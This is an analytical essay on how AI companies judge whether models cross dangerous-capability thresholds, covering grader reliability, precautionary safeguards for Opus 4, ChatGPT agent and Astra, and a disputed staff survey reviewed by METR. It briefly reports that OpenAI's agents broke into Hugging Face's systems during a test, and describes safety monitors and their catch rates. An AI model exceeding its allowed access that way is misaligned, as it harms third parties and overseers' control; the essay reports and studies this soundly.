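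An outsider would now notice that the draft's conclusion doesn't fit a 63% chance of a crossing. But ICD 203 has no rule for how likely a threat must be before someone acts, because intelligence agencies leave that choice to policymakers. Harrow, like any company that borrows the standards, would still have to set its own standard of proof.

### Graders, a rubric and an ombuds

ODNI periodically reviews reports from across the agencies and prepares its findings for Congress. Each agency must also report every year on its own evaluation programme. These programmes assess finished reports, so a bad grade comes too late to stop a flawed report, though it may improve later ones.

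*The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) describes the unpublished 26-page rubric that the graders use. For most of the nine tradecraft standards, they rate a report as poor, fair, good or excellent. Two graders assess each report and can discuss it to reach a consensus, and a third checks the result. The graders also write comments explaining their ratings.

An analyst who thinks a report is biased or politicised can complain to an official in their own agency. If that fails, or if the analyst fears the agency won't keep the complaint confidential, they can go to the ODNI ombuds, who holds no other position at ODNI and can open an inquiry. A later provision, in the U.S. Code's *Collection, Analysis, and Sharing of Intelligence*, requires the director to tell Congress every year how many complaints concerned ICD 203 and what they were about.

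### Whether independent graders agree

Grading is repeatable only if different graders give the same report similar marks. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman ran what they describe as the first empirical investigation of whether they do. They used a simplified rubric that left out the standard on explaining changes, because their reports answered self-contained puzzles with no earlier judgements to compare. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than between the graders. It is 1 if graders agree perfectly. By convention, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.60 or more are good.

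In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students had about half an hour to study the rubric and then graded 27 reports, with three graders for each report. Agreement was poor, at 0.29. In the second, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes practising in small groups, and agreement rose to 0.61. Marcoci and colleagues credit the practice, but the design allows other explanations. They chose the second experiment's 13 reports because graders had disagreed about them most in the first, so agreement might have risen without practice, since extreme results tend to be less extreme when measured again. Students who had practised together also graded the same report, so they may have learned each other's habits as well as the rubric. The confidence interval for the 0.61 figure runs from below zero to 0.89.

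In a larger study, *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) recruited 15 people with postgraduate humanities training and experience marking essays. After two hours of training, each person independently graded the same 64 reports over four days.

| Number of graders whose scores are averaged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

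Marcoci and colleagues conclude that a reliable score needs at least three graders. Removing the standard on visuals, which was a poor fit for these reports, raised the reliability figure for three graders to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of graders.

The figures are higher for larger groups because averaging cancels out graders' individual quirks, not because the graders agreed with each other more. If one grader's reliability is *r*, the standard formula for the reliability of the average of *k* graders is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). When *r* is 0.366, the formula gives 0.90 for fifteen graders, which matches the study's result.

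Averaging scores also helps less when the outcome is yes or no, as it is for a capability threshold. Suppose two separate panels of three grade the same reports, their scores follow a bell curve, and the pass mark is in the middle. With agreement of 0.61 between the panels, they would reach opposite verdicts on about 29% of the reports. Two panels of fifteen would still differ on about 15%. The panels would differ less often if most cases were far from the pass mark, but companies most need a second opinion on the close ones.

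Van Gelder points out that if graders add up the marks, a report with terrible logic can still earn a high total by doing well on everything else. A rule could prevent this, for example by requiring excellent reasoning for an excellent overall grade. In both 2018 experiments, a rule-based system of this kind produced less agreement among groups of three than simple addition did (0.49 against 0.61 after practice). The samples were too small to settle the matter, but a company that made its most important standards compulsory might find that its graders agree less often.

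Some of the 15 graders in the later study complained that the rubric rewarded box-ticking. One felt a report could earn marks just for adding headings and separating its information, even if it did so badly. Others said the rubric penalised a writer who explained a probability wrongly more than one who gave no explanation. An AI company that knew the rubric could exploit both weaknesses.

The graders in these studies were not intelligence professionals, and they scored how well a report was reasoned, not whether its conclusion was true. Three graders might all call Harrow's report excellent and still disagree about whether its model had crossed the threshold. Testing whether determinations are repeatable would require giving several teams the same raw evidence and standards, having them work separately, and comparing their conclusions. Neither study did this with intelligence problems, but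 an AI company could do it with the file from any past determination.

### Whether the standards improve judgement

Even perfect agreement would be of little use if the standards rewarded the wrong things. In the 2018 experiments, the students' scores correlated moderately well with expert ratings of the same reports after practice (0.61, up from 0.29). This suggests the rubric captures something experts recognise as good reasoning, although the experts belonged to the wider research project. The experiments did not test whether better-reasoned reports reach more accurate conclusions.

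The agencies had collected little evidence on this. In a study for RAND, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) examined the structured techniques that agencies promote to reduce bias and meet the standards. In interviews in 2014, they found no agency that routinely measured how these techniques affected the quality of its analysis. The regular grading programmes did not assess accuracy either. The few earlier experiments had mixed results. In one pair, structured testing of hypotheses markedly improved accuracy in the first experiment but had little effect in the second.

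Artner and colleagues then read 63 recent intelligence papers, 18 of which used a structured technique in some form. Those 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue. The reviewers called this a pilot and did not check which papers had proved right. They also found that few of the 63 consistently described the quality of their sources, more than five years after ICD 203 made describing source quality its first tradecraft standard.

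Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that the profession adopted its methods on the authority of respected insiders, without systematic testing, and that some of those methods may make analysis worse. Van Gelder, who worked on the same project as Marcoci, wrote in 2019 that outsiders still didn't know how reliable or valid the official grading was in practice. The main case for borrowing ICD 203 is therefore that a company's determination is easier to check when it lists its sources and assumptions, whether or not listing them improved the company's judgement.

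### Where agencies and companies differ

An AI company owns the model it assesses and can sell it sooner, with fewer restrictions, if it finds that the model is below the threshold. Intelligence agencies have no such financial stake in the weapons they assess. Their analysts can still be biased, for example by fear of missing a threat, but that fear leads them to overstate danger, while a company's commercial interest usually encourages it to understate danger. For a company, the equivalent of the Iraq mistake would be to dismiss every alarming test result as unrealistic and accept every reassuring one.

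The readers also differ. ICD 203 calls the readers of intelligence "customers", but they are officials who need to know about a threat. An AI company's paying customers mostly want to use the model. A wrong determination would mostly harm the public, who have little say over how the company writes its determinations. A standard that tells analysts to serve their customers could therefore mislead a company unless it specified which readers it meant.

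Those readers also lack the powers that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence used to expose the errors in the Iraq estimate. The committee began with about 15,000 pages of assessments and source reports, obtained over 30,000 more and interviewed more than 200 people. The White House still refused to show it the president's daily intelligence briefings. A company that copied ICD 203 into its own policy would get the writing rules without ODNI, the congressional committees or the protected ombuds. Its graders and complaints officer would probably work for the executives who wanted to release the model.

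AI companies can test their assumptions more easily than the American analysts who assessed Iraq's weapons could. The analysts could not enter Iraq's factories at will and had to guess what its government was hiding. A company has the model on its own computers and can repeat a test, change the prompt or give an outside team access. If a determination depends on a doubtful assumption about what the model can do, the company can often test that assumption instead of only disclosing it.

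## Safeguards applied before a threshold was found to be crossed

Several times in 2025 and 2026, Anthropic or OpenAI put stronger safeguards on a model without first finding that it had crossed the relevant threshold. These models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Astra. OpenAI later confirmed that Astra had crossed its threshold, and a laboratory trial has since produced some evidence on the other two.

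### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's stronger safeguards, then called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), were meant for models that crossed an earlier version of its threshold for weapons help to people with basic technical backgrounds. In its safety report for Claude Opus 4, called a system card, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, which can show that it has crossed one. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually involve human participants.

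The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for six other companies. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic estimated that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would mean significant additional risk.

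On that scale, a ratio of 2.53 is acceptable. Anthropic still judged it too close to the line to rule out a crossing. That seems reasonable, since the ratio would have passed 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%. The upper line was less useful because no model could have reached it in this trial, where five times the control group's average was 125%.

The other tests pointed in different directions.

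| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant risk from 5× | 2.53× |
| Two long virology tasks | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% and 72% |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Beat experts on at least 27 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Match the experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, but so was an older model |
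| Four sets of laboratory-research questions | Match people on all four | Matched or beat them on three |

Deloitte's specialists thought the model substantially increased the risk at some stages but made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Ho and Berg, of the research organisation Epoch AI, asked exactly how Anthropic had reached its conclusion from such results. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, makes their question harder to answer. It scored 55% and 64% on the virology tasks, in the middle zone where Anthropic's rules call for more evaluation. Anthropic noted that these scores were below the rule-in line and concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. Other evidence, including an uplift ratio of only 1.70, supported that conclusion, but Anthropic didn't explain how it weighed the tests against each other.

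Anthropic also described its conclusion inconsistently. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had "not determined whether" Opus 4 required ASL-3 and was applying it as a precaution, but the system card lists ASL-3 as "required" for the model. According to Anthropic's announcement, its policy requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, or when the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below one, so ASL-3 was compulsory. But the announcement also presents the step as erring on the side of caution, as if it were optional. These accounts are compatible only if "required" sometimes means that the policy demanded the safeguards and sometimes means that the model was dangerous enough to need them, which nobody had established.

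Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of harmful content, at first only about biological weapons. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect Opus 4's weights. It reserved the right to remove the safeguards if it later found that the model was below the threshold. Soon after releasing its previous top model, Anthropic had decided to protect the next one this way whatever the tests showed, so that it would have the safeguards ready before they were necessary and could improve them through use. In Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan explained that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out" and that the company didn't claim to know it was risky.

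### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent browses the web, runs code and completes tasks for its user. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it would "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, though it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

The test results were again mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on 350 virology questions. It beat them on 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but scored below the median expert. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. ChatGPT agent answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

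Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that didn't refuse dangerous requests. They saw the greatest benefit for graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They thought beginners would still need practical skill and judgement, because the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months, though they worried more about resourceful, persistent novices than about other beginners. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, so the clearest evidence of uplift was about people the threshold doesn't cover.

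OpenAI mainly argued that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that a series of improvements that each look minor can together move a model past the threshold. That is a good reason not to wait for one dramatic jump, but it doesn't identify which release crosses the threshold.

OpenAI's framework has no category for this conclusion. After reviewing the tests, the company's Safety Advisory Group can decide that a model has crossed a threshold, that it hasn't, or that more research is needed. Under the framework, OpenAI also starts work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, but a company that lacks definitive evidence of a crossing may not think one is likely.

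OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, banned offending accounts and had two layers of automated monitors check all of the product's traffic. On deliberately difficult examples, the second monitor caught 84% of the content it should have flagged, but about 35% of what it flagged should have been allowed. The rate in ordinary use may be very different, but precautions like these bring some false alarms.

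In August, OpenAI used almost identical words to announce that it was treating its GPT-5 reasoning model as High. By then, Fortune (2025) had already misunderstood the first announcement, writing that the High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, which OpenAI had said it couldn't establish.

### Astra, August 2026

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that a program's makers don't know about) in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. It also does so if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that OpenAI could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached that view the previous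 night, after several days of tests and expert assessments.

By 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. It also wrote in the same post that it had "determined" that Astra models may have the capability. None of these phrases gives a probability, so a reader could take any of them to mean 5% or 60%.

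OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring the model whenever it was used with tools. It estimated that this monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, partly because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an earlier test. Astra was not involved in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the Astra slowdown may be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

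For a Critical model, OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. It also requires extra safeguards for models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" the Critical level. Neither provision clearly covers a model that may already have reached that level. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls. Whether the framework allowed this depends partly on whether a finding of "cannot rule out" was enough to trigger the halt.

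The final determination came on 1 September. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra meets the Critical threshold. Astra had far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 20 recently disclosed security flaws, and had found two previously unknown flaws during that test. In expert-led assessments, it had also found flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks that exploited them.

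This evidence is much more direct than in the biology cases, because the model did what the threshold describes instead of answering questions about it. But the threshold requires success against "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's public examples are a browser and an operating system. OpenAI also paraphrased "without human intervention" as "without a person guiding each step", which would permit some human guidance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published when the model was released on 3 September, repeats the determination and the paraphrase.

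### Three different claims

Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict, while civil courts usually decide by what is more likely than not. A company likewise needs one standard for concluding that a model has crossed a threshold and another for concluding that it hasn't. If the evidence meets neither standard, the company can't draw either conclusion.

Suppose Harrow, the invented company, calls a threshold "crossed" when the probability of a crossing is at least 90%, and "ruled out" when it is at most 5%.

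| Claim | What it means | Probability of a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed | The evidence meets the standard for a crossing | 90% or more |
| Not ruled out | The evidence fails to meet the standard for being below the threshold | More than 5% |
| Treated as crossed | The company is applying the safeguards for a crossing | Any |

"Not ruled out" covers every model that has "crossed", but it also covers a model with a 6% chance of having crossed. "Treated as crossed" describes how the company acts, so no later discovery about the model could show it to be false.

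A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused about how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had, and asked whether the distinction meant that the company had technically kept an earlier commitment. A company can use the distinction this way if one promise takes effect when a model crosses a threshold and another when the company can't rule out a crossing, because how it describes the model then determines which promise it must keep. Anthropic's 2025 policy was unusually clear that failing to rule out a crossing triggered the safeguards. OpenAI's framework refers to models that reach a threshold, appear likely to cross it or are forecast to reach it, without giving a probability for any of these.

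### How likely is likely enough?

Elementary decision theory offers a way to set that probability. Neither company used it to explain these decisions, so applying it here is an extrapolation.

Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. If the company applies safeguards and the model hasn't crossed, it incurs a cost *C*, which includes delay, computing power and blocked legitimate work. If the company withholds safeguards and the model has crossed, the loss is *L*. Treat the two correct choices as costing nothing extra. Then:

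- applying the safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*
- withholding them has an expected cost of *p* × *L*

Applying them is cheaper when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, so the company should act when *p* exceeds

*p*\* = *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If applying needless safeguards causes a loss of 1 unit and omitting necessary ones causes a loss of 19, *p*\* is 1/20, or 5%. At a probability of 10%, the expected loss is 0.9 with safeguards and 1.9 without them, so the company should apply them. At 3%, the expected losses are 0.97 and 0.57, so it should wait.

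If a policy requires safeguards unless the company can rule out a crossing, its standard for ruling one out is already an implicit rule of this kind. If Harrow rules out a crossing only when the probability is 1% or less, it is acting as though missing safeguards were 99 times as bad as needless ones. Harrow may not have meant to take that position, and outsiders can't challenge it unless Harrow states it.

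Of the formula's inputs, *L* is the hardest to estimate. It depends on how much damage an attack would do, how likely someone is to attempt one with the model, and how much of the harm the safeguards would prevent. If the safeguards would prevent only half, *L* falls from 19 to 9.5 and *p*\* rises to about 9.5%. People who agree that a crossing is 3% likely will still disagree about what to do if one of them puts *L* at 19 and another at 99. Someone who regards the possible loss as practically infinite will want safeguards at any probability above zero, so the formula won't help them choose between models.

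People can also dispute whose costs and losses count. The company bears much of *C*, while the public would suffer most of *L*. If Harrow counted all of its own cost but only 1 of the 19 units of loss, it would wait until a crossing was 50% likely. *C* can also be smaller if safeguards are already planned. Anthropic had already decided to build its safeguards, so applying them to Opus 4 probably cost less than building them from scratch. With *C* at 0.25 and *L* still at 19, *p*\* is 1.3%.

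### Beginners in a real laboratory

The 153-participant laboratory trial that the CSIS explainer cites took place in summer 2025 and provides a later check on the two biology decisions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without the usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked without instruction, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

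On the main measure, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The AI group did better on other measures. At growing cells, one of the core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues devised an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

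The trial was too small for the observed success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

A rough calculation shows how much the main result should change an assessor's estimate. Suppose that, before the trial, she thought there was a 20% chance that the models had crossed a threshold, and assumed that they had no effect if they hadn't. If crossing means tripling a novice's odds of finishing the core tasks, the observed counts reduce that chance to about 4%. If it means doubling them, the chance falls only to just under 10%. With *p*\* at 5%, she would remove the safeguards in the first case and keep them in the second, but she can't determine from the words "significantly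 help" which case applies.

The trial is more relevant to Opus 4, which participants could use from the start, than to ChatGPT agent, which wasn't among the models listed. Participants could switch between models, so the result doesn't isolate Opus 4's effect. The tasks left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants had only four hours of training in using AI. A determined attacker might get much more from a model, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk. The Frontier Model Forum, to which both companies belong, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, although funders had no authority over the design.

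So the trial makes it less likely that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to act. Whether it was wrong depends on what the company could have known in May 2025, before the trial began. The trial also weakens the evidence from written plans. People scored 2.5 times as well on a plan with Opus 4's help, but in the trial a similar set of models gave beginners at most a modest advantage in the lab.

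### Precaution and the purpose of a threshold

The best argument for applying safeguards without a finding is that findings come late. Hong and colleagues published their results nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4, and by then the companies had moved on to newer models. Anthropic says that determining a model's status takes longer as the model nears a threshold, which is also when a mistake is most likely. If OpenAI had waited for its final determination on Astra before acting, it would have had a Critical model under weaker controls for 25 more days. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce threats from weapons of mass destruction, praises OpenAI's treatment of ChatGPT agent as the kind of precaution that biosecurity needs.

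Critics can reply that if a company applies safeguards whenever it can't rule out a crossing, the threshold no longer separates the models that need safeguards from those that don't. Whether a company can rule out a crossing depends on its tests as well as its model, and easy tests can't rule one out once capable models pass them. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult". If that continues, every new flagship model will get the safeguards, whatever "significantly help" means. Anthropic came close to this with Opus 4, when it made its decision before the model's results were in.

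A company that applies safeguards without ever finding that a threshold was crossed has no finding to defend. It can say that it chose to be careful, and later that it no longer needs to be, without publishing a claim that anyone could test. Outsiders may not be able to check the safeguards either. The forum post *ChatGPT Agent* argues that a claim to have met OpenAI's High security standard would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

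The objection is weaker when precaution is temporary. OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a definite answer about Astra in less than four weeks and published some of its reasons, so critics can now compare those reasons with the wording of the threshold. Anthropic promised to keep evaluating Opus 4 but set no deadline for an answer. A company could apply safeguards at once and publish its estimate of *p*, the level of *p* at which it acts, and a date by which it will make a finding. The threshold would still matter, because the company would eventually have to say whether the model had crossed it.

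## A staff survey as evidence that Claude could not automate research

Anthropic also has a threshold for models that could automate research. In February 2026 it concluded that its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below that threshold, mainly because of a survey of 16 of its own employees. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. The source grading that intelligence analysts practise can be used to examine this kind of evidence.

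### The argument for "very low" risk

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first of the periodic public risk assessments that its framework now requires. Anthropic's best guess was that automated research is the threat most likely to transform the world. It could upset the balance of power between countries, give models with dangerous goals the means to pursue them, or speed up AI progress so much that other risks arrive sooner.

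The threshold covered models that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic used AI research as a stand-in for other fields and argued that Opus 4.6 was not at, or very close to, full automation. It considered this enough to call the risk low for the time being, and rated it "very low" overall.

Most of Anthropic's tests gave little support to this argument, because the model did too well on them. It reached or nearly reached the top score on most of one set of internal research tasks. On another set it scored 0.613, when a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that it was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The designer of the tests had set that threshold by judgement. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought the pace had been steady, but had low confidence in that estimate.

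The remaining evidence was a survey. Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that manages a model's work). According to Anthropic, none thought this more likely than not. Staff said the model couldn't manage a week of ambiguous work by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. A doubling of productivity is relevant to whether AI was "dramatically accelerating" research, but Anthropic argued only about full automation.

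### What METR found

METR reviewed the argument that spring, with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. One of its more serious objections was that the lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 1% would have given the same answers as sixteen who each put it at 45%. If a 5% chance were enough to require new safeguards, Anthropic would need none in the first case but would need them urgently in the second.

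The survey's wording was also biased towards a reassuring answer. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the level of safeguards above ASL-3, and staff read in the introduction that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered this a minor issue.

Five people initially chose a higher probability. Anthropic messaged them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it read only summaries of the exchanges. But Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so the procedure could correct overestimates of the risk but not underestimates. The Senate committee criticised a similar asymmetry in how analysts treated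 sources on Iraq.

One of the five never gave a direct answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but counted the missing answer as a "no" in its report. In its original review, METR classed this as a significant issue. An accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-ups, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

METR treated the small sample as a minor weakness. If the 16 had been a random sample and all had said no, up to about 17% of all technical staff might still have said yes, at 95% confidence. A larger sample would measure staff opinion more precisely, but the opinion could still be wrong. In METR's randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The trial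 shows that regular users can misjudge a tool's effect on their own work. But the programmers overrated AI, so the trial gives no reason to think that Anthropic's staff underrated it.

METR also objected to the argument around the survey, saying that progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. It added that Anthropic had given no argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous research, such as work on biological weapons.

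METR rated none of these issues critical (severe enough to change the conclusion), but only because it had other evidence. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the work, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a field of research. If METR had relied on Anthropic's original report alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. The weak evidence did no harm here because the model seemed to be well below the threshold, but the same survey could easily mislead Anthropic about a model closer to the threshold.

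METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and either an option such as "<1%" or a free choice of percentage. It also suggested looking at earlier signs of acceleration, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let METR publish it without redactions. METR expected the company to disclose the missing answer and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, because the report had left out the word "modest".

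### A new definition and a closer call

Anthropic reworded the threshold in April and July, without citing METR's review as a reason. Under the July text, either of two conditions meets the threshold. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost "within a factor of 5". On the natural reading, if a researcher costs $600,000 a year, a model could cost up to $3 million a year to do the same work and still qualify. A model could therefore cross the threshold because prices fell, without any change in its abilities.

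In the other situation, AI progress reaches "double the rate" that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation substantially caused the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would give an 81-fold gain, because two years of progress would happen in one.

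The July text also excludes cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing, which some readers might have counted. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed to a threefold gain per year, and AI's help keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate compared with what would have happened otherwise, but the threshold isn't met because the observed pace hasn't risen. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might continue without accelerating. The drawback is that a company could come to depend heavily on AI for research without meeting this part of the threshold.

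The February survey would be of limited use under this definition. A model that can't replace a junior researcher can't replace the whole staff, but it might still help double the pace of progress.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) applied the new definition. According to an article on Webull, Anthropic rated the risk low and judged that its models did not meet the threshold. It thought AI had made its research much faster, but not twice as fast, and was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy.

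The August evidence included CoBench, a test that Mowshowitz says measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems Anthropic has already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could replace its research staff. An unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, Claude Mythos Preview 54.8% and the newer Mythos 5 50.3%. Mythos Preview's lead over Mythos 5 is odd, because Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. In June, METR (2026) had also found Mythos 5 generally better than an early version of Mythos Preview on 38 hard software tasks. CoBench may therefore measure something narrower than research ability.

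Anthropic still reported its staff's views, which had changed. According to Mowshowitz, a substantial number of engineers now said that models might fully replace junior employees within several months.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, which it called an early warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's accompanying estimate that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration.

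The threshold, a doubling, falls inside that interval. Anthropic's definition requires only that automation be a "plausible" cause, but it sets no standard of proof for the doubling. Outsiders can't determine whether the doubling happened, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most heavily.

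### Grading a source and its information

British naval intelligence devised the Admiralty code, a system for grading intelligence, around the start of the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. An analyst gives each item a letter for the source and a number for the information, so a doubtful report from a usually reliable source gets B4.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
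|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Impossible to judge | 6 | Impossible to judge |

F and 6 mean that the analyst doesn't know, so a new source with no record gets an F, not an E.

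The scales are separate because an honest source can be mistaken and a habitual liar can tell the truth. If analysts gave each item a single mark, they might let their trust in the source decide whether they believed the story.

To choose the letter, an analyst considers the source's record, its access to the information, its competence to understand it, and whether it gains if others believe it. Anthropic's staff had excellent access, since they worked with the model. Their competence was mixed, because recognising a model's mistakes today is a different skill from forecasting what it could do in three months with better tools. They also worked for a company that gains from a finding of low risk. To choose the number, the analyst considers whether the information makes sense and whether independent sources support it.

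The next table shows grades for the evidence on Opus 4.6. The grades are illustrative, and neither Anthropic nor METR assigned them. The last column isn't part of the code.

| Evidence | Grade | Reason | Bearing on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey as published: none of 16 thought so | C5 | Good access, but a stake in the answer; one person never answered | Weak |
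| Survey as corrected: 15 below 50%, one missing | C2 | Same source; METR saw the questions and summaries of the follow-ups | Weak, because "below 50%" covers too much |
| Internal benchmark: 0.613 against a line of 0.6 | B2 | Anthropic had no motive to invent an unwelcome score, but outsiders can't repeat the test | Weak; it points the other way |
| METR's tests: the model fell short | B2 | Skilled testers with less at stake | Fairly strong |
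| Public use: no credible report of an automated field | F2 | A vast number of unidentified users | Moderate, since a company might keep a success secret |
| Usage data: Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February | C3 | Anthropic has the records, but its own models did the rating | Moderate; it measures what Claude did, not what it could do |

The usage figure comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September. The same measure had reached 26% by August, the number Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

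The two survey rows have the same letter but different numbers, which shows that the published claim was at fault and that the staff were as trustworthy as before. The last column shows what the code leaves out, since a true statement from a good source can still have little bearing on the question. Opus 4.6 almost certainly scored 0.613, but that score is relevant only if the test resembles a researcher's job.

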